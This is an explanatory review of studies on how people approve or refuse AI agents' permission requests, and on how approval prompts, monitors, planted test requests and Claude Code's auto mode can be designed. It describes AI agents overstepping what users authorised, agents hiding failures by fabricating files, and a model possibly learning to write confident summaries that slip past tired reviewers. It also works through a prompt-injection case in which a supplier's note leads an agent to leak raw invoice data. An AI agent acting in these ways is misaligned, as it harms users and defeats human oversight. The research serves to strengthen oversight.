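When an AI agent asks for approval, someone still has to refuse the harmful requests. Four studies from 2026 examined how people do this. Anthropic and Yan each planted requests that people should have refused, so their results show how often people caught them. The other two analysed code reviewers' records and asked developers how they deal with permission prompts.

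All four studies concern the question "May I do this?". None tested how well people answer "Did you send this?", so the experiments with login requests are still the closest evidence on that question.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

In the largest test, which Anthropic commissioned, 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. A research vendor had hired them for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The command appeared partway through each session and replaced only the text of a prompt, so approving it did no damage.

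The model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers approved 800 of those 937 and refused only six commands that the model allowed. The other figures in this table come from subtraction.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

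A human check would have been most useful for the 116 commands that the model allowed, but testers refused only 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands the model blocked. The commands it allowed were probably less obviously dangerous, so people missed them too. Having the testers review everything the model allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random. If it didn't, the people who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

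Repetition within the session can't explain most of the mistakes, because about 83% of the testers who saw the harmful command early approved it. They may have picked up the habit of approving requests while using other software. They also had little reason to care, since wrecking the test environment would have had no consequences for them.

A developer protecting their own files might therefore do better than 13.6%. But people are often more careful than usual when they know they are being evaluated, so the setting could have biased the result in either direction.

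The testers' level of skill is also unclear. The article's text calls them "paid professional testers", while a chart by Anthropic calls them "paid developers". A tester who couldn't read shell commands could have missed the danger even with full attention.

The article also does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all the prompts they see. If the testers refused harmless prompts at a similar rate, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse the dangerous command. That would mean some of them were reading the prompts, but far too few to rely on.

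Anthropic was promoting auto mode, so it had a commercial interest in people doing badly and its model doing well. With this many testers, chance would typically move the 13.6% by no more than about two percentage points. The choice of commands matters more, because they were clearly dangerous and a model trained to block such commands should do well on them.

An earlier test gives some support for the model's score. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code went beyond what its user had authorised, and the model missed 17% of them, close to the 11% it missed here. In the same post, the company called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. It still advises people to do their own review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

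### What Claude Code's users do

Records of ordinary use avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but they can't show what share of harmful requests people catch. Anthropic used such records to report that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier post from the company gave the figure as 93%, and neither article explains the difference.

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting Claude Code run certain shell commands without asking. Some of these rules are narrow, but Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

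Anthropic doesn't make clear whether those are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. Either way, between a quarter and a half of users had a rule that lets an agent do almost anything without asking. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

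The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that people still receive. The users most tired of prompts have often switched them off, and people are most likely to have exempted the commands they approve most readily. A rate this high after so many exemptions suggests that the remaining prompts aren't reserved for difficult decisions.

Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

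This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled test, because users chose their own mode. The company advised users to review high-stakes changes manually, and those who did would have had more manual sessions in which serious harm was possible. Some of the harmful actions may also have run under a broad allow-rule, without anyone seeing a prompt.

### Requests that go beyond the task

Yan tested 113 US residents from outside the software industry, using everyday requests in plain English. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading the participant's private messages, went beyond what those tasks required.

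Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group of 34 people decided on every action. For another 44, a model had already allowed eight of the necessary actions and referred the other ten actions to the participant. The remaining 35 began by setting rules for whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

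The table gives the share of prompts for each excess action that participants approved.

| Action beyond the task | Asked about every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
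| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| **All seven** | **40.3%** | **46.1%** | **66.8%** |

Under automated review, the model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. The figure therefore measures the participants' errors, not the model's.

These participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. Those who decided on every action caught about 60% of the excess requests and approved 94% of the necessary ones, so they weren't refusing at random.

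But an action outside the task can be harmless, or even welcome. Some people may want the travel insurance the assistant offered, and nearly everyone let it call the airport. Excluding the airport call, approval falls to 32%, 40% and 61% in the three groups. Personal preference is a weaker explanation for letting an assistant read private messages, yet at least a third of each group approved this when asked.

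With automated review, seven of the ten requests that reached participants were excessive, compared with seven of 18 when people decided on everything. Yan had also told participants in the automated review group that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request. They had more reason to be suspicious, but they approved slightly more of the excessive requests. The difference of about six points is small, and the study took around 11 minutes, so people had little time to learn how often refusing was right. Still, the result suggests that sending people a higher proportion of bad requests doesn't automatically make them refuse more.

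### Why most of the rules said "ask"

In 114 of the 140 rules (81%) that participants wrote in Yan's study, they told the assistant to ask first. They forbade the action in only 16 and allowed it in ten. They therefore had to make most of the decisions during the simulated day, even though writing rules in advance should let people decide calmly, before an agent makes a particular request.

The categories were part of the problem. The "spending money" category included both the ride to the airport, which participants needed, and the lounge pass, which nobody had requested, so a fixed rule for that category would have either blocked the ride or allowed the pass.

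Participants' earlier answers support this explanation. Before the task, Yan had asked everyone about two examples from each category. People who later wrote rules had given different answers to the two examples in 66 cases, and in 53 of these they chose "ask" as the rule for the whole category. In another 52 cases, they had wanted the assistant to ask about both examples, and they chose "ask" as the rule in 51 of them.

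But broad categories don't fully explain the choice. Every request for private information during the simulated day went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate. Only ten of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Participants couldn't have known that no legitimate request would come up, and "ask" let them postpone the decision.

People often approved actions they had earlier ruled out. In 56 cases, a participant had said the assistant should never take a certain kind of action, but then wrote a rule that made it ask first. Participants approved 24 of those requests. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, but the "ask" rule protected them less than their original answer would have.

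The 66.8% approval rate leaves out people whose rules had already decided the request. Someone who chose "never" for private information didn't receive those requests, so they couldn't refuse them. A fairer comparison counts every excess action, whether a person or a rule decided on it. By that measure, 60% of the excess actions went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% and 46% in the other two groups.

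After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer excess actions than the group that decided on everything. That difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the rules group and the automated review group did not. After random assignment ended, Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group only. Leaving them out made the gap slightly larger, so they don't account for the result.

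The experiment can't show why people with rules approved more. They may have taken the request as proof that the assistant was following their instructions, and so trusted it more. They felt no less protected, as participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

As in Anthropic's test, participants had nothing real to lose. The bank account, the messages and the $25 were imaginary, and people might guard their own more closely.

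### Reviewers who approve more over time

Neither experiment followed the same people for long. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used public records from seven months of 2025 to look for changes in how programmers reviewed code written by AI agents. An agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared project. A reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment.

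The researchers analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. They divided the reviews into ten groups by how many the reviewer had already done. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the least experienced group to 42.4% in the most experienced, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Pooling the reviews gives more weight to people who review a lot. When Yu and colleagues compared each person's earlier and later reviews and counted every reviewer equally, the approval rate rose less, from 30.5% to 36.6%. About half of the reviewers approved more often in their later reviews, and 28% approved less often.

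Approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% to 41.7% by July. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by humans fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about all code.

Reviewers may have been right to approve more of the agents' code, since their makers updated the agents during 2025 and the code may have improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out or give a catch rate.

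Approval tracked the number of reviews someone had done more closely than the date, which suggests that steady improvement in the agents is not the full explanation. However, each person's experience grows over time, so the effects of experience and time are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which kinds of change an agent handles well, in which case they could safely approve more.

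Yu and colleagues see the drop in comments as a sign of habituation, reasoning that a reviewer who had merely come to trust the agent would still inspect its code as closely. But comments mostly reflect the problems reviewers find, not how closely they look. If the agent's code got better, reviewers would comment less and approve more even if they stayed equally careful.

The median time between an agent submitting its work and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't show whether people reviewed the work more carefully. The figure includes time spent in a queue, so a reviewer could open a pull request after 13 hours and approve it in ten seconds.

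People who stop approving each action may still be monitoring the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code's users. New users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. Some had apparently stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble. That could be a sensible way to supervise an agent if users can see the harm in time and undo it.

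### Why developers stop reading

The records don't show what people were thinking when they approved requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. They then surveyed another group, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests.

Almost half of those respondents (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, while a third said they skimmed them and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. That may be an underestimate, since people don't always notice such changes in themselves.

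Several of the reasons people gave are consistent with habituation. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said the requests were so alike that "I stopped caring". Another described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely.

Other reasons had more to do with time. One developer said that reading everything defeats the purpose of using a fast agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, described generating the code, testing that it worked and shipping it unread. Both knew what they were skipping, so a more eye-catching prompt might not have changed their decision.

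Three interviewees paid less attention when the agent was working in a sandbox, an isolated space that limits what it can damage, and 31.8% of respondents watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Approving quickly is reasonable in these cases if the sandbox works and the agent's record on easy tasks is some guide to how it will handle the next, harder one.

About three-quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If they do this consistently, they should catch more of the dangerous requests than their overall habits suggest. But people have to notice that a request is unusual before they can decide to read it carefully, and in Anthropic's test most people approved a clearly dangerous command.

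The survey recruited volunteers through professional networks and social media and relied on their own accounts of what they do, so it can't show how many developers read their prompts. It suggests that a tool that learns from a user's past approvals may treat approvals given in a rush as evidence of a lasting preference.

### Why the catch rates differ

Two other experiments help explain the gap between Anthropic's 13.6% and Yan's 60%. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports that volunteers shown a conventional approval prompt caught 45% of unsafe requests.

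The other experiment used finished code instead of permission prompts. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect that the provided checks didn't catch. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

| Study | What people were doing | How common the problem was | Share caught |
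|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding, with prompts along the way | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Coding with an agent | Two tasks in six | 39% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | Reviewing requests | Six requests in 12 | 45% |
| Yan, every action | Supervising an assistant | Seven requests in 18 | 60% |

People caught Anthropic's dangerous command far less often than the unsafe requests in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Anthropic's command was dangerous on its face, while the paper's conventional prompts often left out the facts that made a request unsafe, so the difficulty of spotting the danger can't explain the difference. If Anthropic's testers could read the command, they had the information they needed but didn't use it.

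How well people caught harmful requests probably depended a great deal on their main task. Yan's participants only had to judge the assistant's requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish some coding and each prompt interrupted them.

Harmful requests were also much rarer in Anthropic's test than in Yan's, but rarity probably doesn't explain the whole gap between their results. In the search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, rarity reduced detection by only about half as much, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

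The number of prompts may add to the effect. Yan's participants saw at most 18, while some of Anthropic's testers had already answered 50 or more. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), Turan argues that a system that sends every action to a reviewer who is getting tired can be less safe than one that sends only a few. The lower catch rate late in Anthropic's sessions is consistent with this, but a firm test would need to assign the number of prompts at random.

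A warning can help, though perhaps not by much. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people tasks to complete with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Of those shown a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder with every answer and 25% of those interrupted by an alert at a suspicious point. The paper gives conflicting sizes for the three groups, so the exact differences are uncertain. These figures are for noticing a problem, which is easier than refusing a request because of it.

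Catch rates can vary widely within one experiment. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed the defect in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% at another. Skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Participants caught 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had scored. But in 79% of the misses where they rated their confidence, they rated it four or five out of five, so asking people whether they have checked carefully is a weak safeguard.

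Developers using an agent at work resemble Anthropic's testers more than Yan's participants. The developers are busy with something else, they may see dozens of prompts, and harmful ones are probably rarer than one per session. But they have their own files to protect, which should make them more careful. Yan's 60% is closer to what people can manage when all they have to do is judge requests for a few minutes.

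## What a confirmation request should show, and when it should come

People can refuse a harmful request only if they can tell it is harmful, and some requests give them no way to tell. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in one supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

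Every detail of this request is fine. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. The harm comes from what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a banned recipient, is visible in the request itself.

### Four versions of a request

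To expose cumulative violations, Hossain and colleagues designed a request around four principles:

1. Quote the user's original restriction word for word, so that they don't have to remember it.
2. Show the exact action, with the tool, file and recipient that the system will use.
3. State the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps in one place.
4. Link each statement to the recorded events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

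In the invoice example, the screen shows the quoted restriction, "summary totals only", at the top. Text just above the buttons shows that the attachment contains material from the raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the user still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

The researchers tested the design on 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four versions, with 20 people per version. The first three gave people progressively more information. The fourth, which followed all four principles, contained the same facts as the third but organised them differently.

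| What people saw | Harmful requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by the four principles | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

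False approvals fell by about 31 percentage points from the first version to the last, and more than 22 of those points came from giving people more information. Organising the information may have helped further, but it is hard to be sure with so few people per version. After adjusting for task type and other factors, the fourth version reduced false approvals by an estimated 7.9 points compared with the log, with a plausible range from a reduction of nearly 20 points to an increase of almost four.

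People decided about five seconds faster with the fourth version than with the log, but took twice as long as with the short description. They found both fuller versions more demanding, and still approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests with all the evidence on the screen. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 such requests with the fourth version and the same number with the log, possibly because one sentence is too short to explain a long chain.

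Half of the requests in the study were harmful, so the extra reading prevented more false approvals per hour than it would in ordinary work. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and people perform as they did in the study. Replacing the short description with the fourth version would prevent one false approval in about every 3,200 requests, while users would spend about 15 extra hours reading and wrongly refuse about 190 more good requests. If one request in 100 is harmful, preventing one false approval would take about an hour and a half of extra reading and 19 more wrong refusals. The fuller request is therefore worth using where harm is fairly likely or would be severe, but not for every prompt in a coding session.

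### Reviewing a plan or approving each step

An agent can ask less often by showing the user a plan before it starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers already planned work with the agent and set limits in advance, as well as watching it run and checking the results.

A plan shows the user, in one place, steps that might look harmless one at a time, such as reading a salary file and then posting to a public page. Claude Code users also reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single actions. But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later tool call.

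A plan also can't account for what the agent will read along the way. In the invoice example, the agent would have planned at the start to add up the invoices and send the totals, and the user would have been right to approve that. The agent changed course only after it read the supplier's note.

People can miss visible faults in a plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as banking and booking flights. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan. Letting people edit the plans improved the worst of them a little, but made the correct ones slightly worse on average.

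In one task in the same experiment, the plan was correct but the agent often chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 6% of attempts ended correctly when the agent worked from its own plan without supervision, compared with 23% when participants could check and change each step. Participants involved at each step could catch mistakes that no plan would have shown, though most attempts still failed.

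*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it appeared. A plan can prevent some problematic actions, but the user still has to recognise the others when they come up.

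Asking earlier isn't always safer. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules before the simulated day blocked fewer excess actions than those who decided on each action as it came up.

### Where to place the checks

A designer can have the agent pause for approval at chosen points, rather than once for the whole plan or at every step. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where those pauses should go.

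In an initial study, eight people supervised commercial agents that asked for confirmation only at the end, and seven disliked this. When the result looked wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from there. Asking for confirmation more often reduces that work but interrupts the user more.

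The model looks for the schedule that takes the least time overall. In simplified form, if an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and takes *n* steps between checks, the expected time spent on checking and repair is

time to check + (1 − *p*^*n*) × time to find, correct and redo the mistake.

A longer gap between checks means fewer of them, but it raises the chance of a mistake and the amount of work to redo. The full model lets accuracy and timing vary by step, and works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks that requires the least work overall.

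One task in the study was editing an image in 12 steps, each of which took ten seconds and had a 91% chance of success. The chance of getting all 12 right is 0.91^12, or about 32%, so a single check at the end would find a mistake roughly two times in three. If the mistake was in the first step, redoing the work would take the agent 120 seconds. Checking after every four steps would cut that to 40 seconds but interrupt the user two more times. In simulations of a similar task with 16 steps, the model placed a check after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower, and only at the end when it was 99%.

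Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedule on 48 people supervising simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The extra checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late.

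These results concern efficiency and apply only partly to security. Participants didn't try approving every step, although in the simulations frequent checks took longer than the model's schedule. The model also assumes that people recognise a mistake when they check. In the preliminary study, participants failed to identify the agent's error in five of 40 trials, and a deliberately disguised action would be harder to spot.

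More importantly, the model counts only time and assumes the agent can fix any mistake by redoing the step. That is reasonable for a wrong item in a shopping basket but not for a deleted database. Under this model, an agent that is 99.9% accurate might need no checks before the end of a task, even if one step would permanently delete customer records. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

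An irreversible action needs a check before it happens, because a request that comes afterwards is only a notification, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* puts it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. It also recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as saving an email as a draft or moving a file to a recycle bin. The user can check these later without having to catch every mistake in advance.

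Some products already adjust the kind of supervision to the risk. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, to require the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and to decline some high-risk tasks.

A sensible arrangement for the invoice task would have the user approve the plan at the start, leave the agent alone while it reads and calculates, and then receive a full request before it sends anything. That request would have to show what the agent had done since the initial approval.

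### Why the agent shouldn't write the request

An agent that followed the supplier's hidden instruction might describe report.csv as "monthly totals for the auditor", and the user would have no reason to doubt it. An agent can also misdescribe its work when there is no attacker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their own failures, for instance by fabricating files.

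The text of a request should therefore come from a record that the agent can't change. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps such a record. It logs every tool call the agent makes, with the actual details and effects, and tracks which files the agent made from which others. Before an important action, it compares the likely effect with the user's restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown.

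If the agent reads three files and writes a fourth, the monitor gives the new file the history of all three, even if the agent used only one. This can link a harmless file to sensitive data, but it prevents the agent from hiding where data came from by copying it into a new file.

In a test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed seven and classified six as unknown. Of 120 harmless actions, it wrongly flagged five and classified two as unknown. It detected 86% of cumulative violations, but only 60% when the researchers switched off file tracking and 64% when parts of the record were missing. Many real tools may not report everything they do, so the detection rate at a company could be closer to 64% than to 86%.

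The researchers also had the monitor block anything it classified as a violation or unknown, without a human reviewer. In 120 runs with one small model as the agent, the number in which the agent carried out a harmful action fell from 52 to six. The number of harmless tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100.

A trusted record can still mislead people if it is wrong or incomplete. If the monitor misses the connection between report.csv and the raw rows, the user sees a request that looks safe and thoroughly checked. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the study doesn't show how many would have caught a wrong one. Hossain and colleagues say this needs testing. They cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster also gave them false confidence.

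### Tying the approval to the action

The system must carry out exactly the action the user approved. Suppose the user approves sending report.csv and the agent then rewrites the file before sending it. The name and recipient are the same, but the user never approved the new contents.

A system can use a digital fingerprint to check that the action it is about to take is the one the user approved. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the command, the recipient and the contents of the file. The system stores the code when it asks the user, computes it again just before acting, and asks again if the two codes differ. Hossain and colleagues' system also ties each approval to the details the person reviewed. The audit by Kodathala and colleagues showed that several agent frameworks don't.

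Approval of a plan can't be tied to an exact action in the same way, because a plan doesn't specify every detail. A user who approves "pay this month's invoices" has not approved a particular amount to a particular account. The system should still ask about the payment, or at least check it against limits the user has set.

#### The Bybit theft

A 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit shows why tying an approval to an action isn't enough. Several authorised people had to sign transfers out of an offline Bybit wallet. They signed what looked like a routine transfer to an online Bybit wallet, but they had authorised a different transaction, and thieves drained the offline wallet of its ether.

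Bybit, citing its forensic review, said that hackers from the Lazarus Group had gained access to the systems of Safe, the outside provider of the wallet software, and deceived the signers. Bybit had an obvious interest in placing the fault elsewhere, but it said that two forensic firms had found no sign of a compromise in its own systems and that Safe had confirmed the breach.

A confirmation system must show people the true action, and it must carry out only what they approved. Bybit's signatures met only the second condition. They were genuine and applied to the transaction that went through, so a fingerprint of that transaction would have matched, but the signers had seen something else on their screens.

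Having several signers didn't help because they all relied on the same false information. If three people each catch 60% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, only about 6% of those requests will get past all three. But if they all rely on a screen that a thief controls, the third person makes almost no difference.

The signers could have checked the transaction's full details on the separate hardware device that held the keys, but they approved it without doing so, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM. An independent display protects people only if they read it, and the signers had little reason to because the transfer seemed routine.

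For an AI agent, the equivalent would be for the user to confirm large payments on a device that neither the agent nor the pages it visits can alter. The device would need to show the amount and the payee clearly enough for a busy person to notice if either was wrong.

### How overseeing agents may erode the skill it needs

A clear and truthful request still needs someone who can judge it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents gradually makes people worse at overseeing them. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and so is less prepared to step in when the machine fails.

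The argument can also be applied to coding agents. Developers learn to recognise a dangerous database command by writing many database commands themselves. Once an agent writes them all, developers get less practice and lose track of how the system works. If the agent is usually right, they also rarely have reason to disagree with it. When it does propose a harmful command, they are out of practice and expect to approve it.

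Mitchell and colleagues add that this could affect what the agents learn. If a developer trains a model to produce work that users approve, and tired users approve anything that sounds confident, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk, not an observed effect.

The argument is plausible, but most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from other kinds of automation, from people's own reports and from early studies of AI use, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures whether someone who has approved agents' actions for a year catches fewer harmful ones. The argument also applies mainly to the question "May I do this?", because people don't need technical practice to remember whether they sent an instruction.

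Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long process. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Rapid change could also weaken their argument, because it may lead agents to make fewer mistakes.

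### Testing whether reviewers are paying attention

Warning people about the dangers may not be enough to keep them careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers and found that 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Those developers were more likely than the others to approve actions without close review, even after adjustment for how much they used agents. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. These results are self-reported and don't show that awareness causes carelessness, but they give little support to training that only describes the risks.

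Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring attention directly with planted errors, which they call canaries. A company occasionally inserts a request that the reviewer should refuse. If the reviewer approves it, nothing harmful happens, and the company can respond with a break, a change of task or more training. The share of canaries refused gives an estimate of the catch rate, which an approval rate does not.

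That estimate needs a lot of tests. If a reviewer refuses 12 of 20 planted requests, their measured catch rate is 60%, but chance could easily move it by 20 points in either direction. With 100 tests, the margin falls to about ten points. A company can reach 100 tests sooner by pooling a whole team's results, which would still show whether its approvals offer much protection.

Choosing the tests is also difficult. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A fair test therefore has to be a request that nearly everyone would refuse. But such requests are easier to spot than many real attacks, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high.

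Planted requests might also improve attention by making requests that deserve refusal less rare. If one real request in 10,000 is harmful, adding one test for every 100 requests raises the share that reviewers should refuse to about 1%. Missing a test also has consequences for the reviewer, who might lose little from a real attack on their employer. But the people in Yan's study who received a higher proportion of bad requests refused no more of them.

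A long run of approvals is easy to detect but hard to interpret. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 100 in a row about 37% of the time. If one in 10,000 is harmful, that rises to 99%. An unbroken run is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, but a good reason to send a test request.

Review time is another clue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviewers who get faster while their approval rate stays the same, or who take no longer as the agent's actions become more complex. Someone who approves a full page of evidence in two seconds can't have read it. But taking longer doesn't prove a reviewer is careful, since people who know their employer is timing them can wait before they click. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that employers could also use the data to judge workers' performance.

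Even visible effort can be misleading. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants ran tests and inspected the agent's output, so a log of their activity would have made them look diligent, but they often didn't do the one check that would have exposed the defect.

To deal with tiredness and lost practice, Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, shifts, task rotation, and regular work without AI. These are still only proposals for overseeing agents, as are alarms based on review time. Anthropic has used planted requests, but only to measure attention, not to find out whether regular tests would improve it.

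Many of these measures also require an employer with several reviewers. A bank could rotate the staff who approve an agent's payments and make sure none of them benefits from approving quickly. A programmer working alone with a coding agent has nobody to take over when they get tired, and is also the person who most wants the work finished.

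## Letting software decide the routine requests

A programmer with no colleagues to share the reviewing can hand much of it to software. In automated review, a model or a set of rules, rather than a person, allows or blocks an agent's actions. Software seems unaffected by long sessions. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic found that its reviewing model's catch rate stayed flat as sessions got longer, while the testers' rate fell.

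### How Claude Code's auto mode works

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code start most interactive sessions in auto mode unless someone has chosen another setting. An action the agent proposes can go through five steps.

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can block an action or force a prompt. Narrow rules that allow a command still work, but auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
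2. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead. So do edits inside the project, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. The reviewing model checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick check flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
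5. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If nobody is there to ask, it stops.

The second look in step 4 prevents many interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. When Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second look cut this to 0.4%. But on the 52 real cases of overreach, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%.

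If the reviewing model wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent would have to take about 5,000 of them to collect 20 wrong blocks. Reaching the 20-block limit therefore suggests that the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, or that the reviewing model has misunderstood the task, and either is a good reason to bring in a person.

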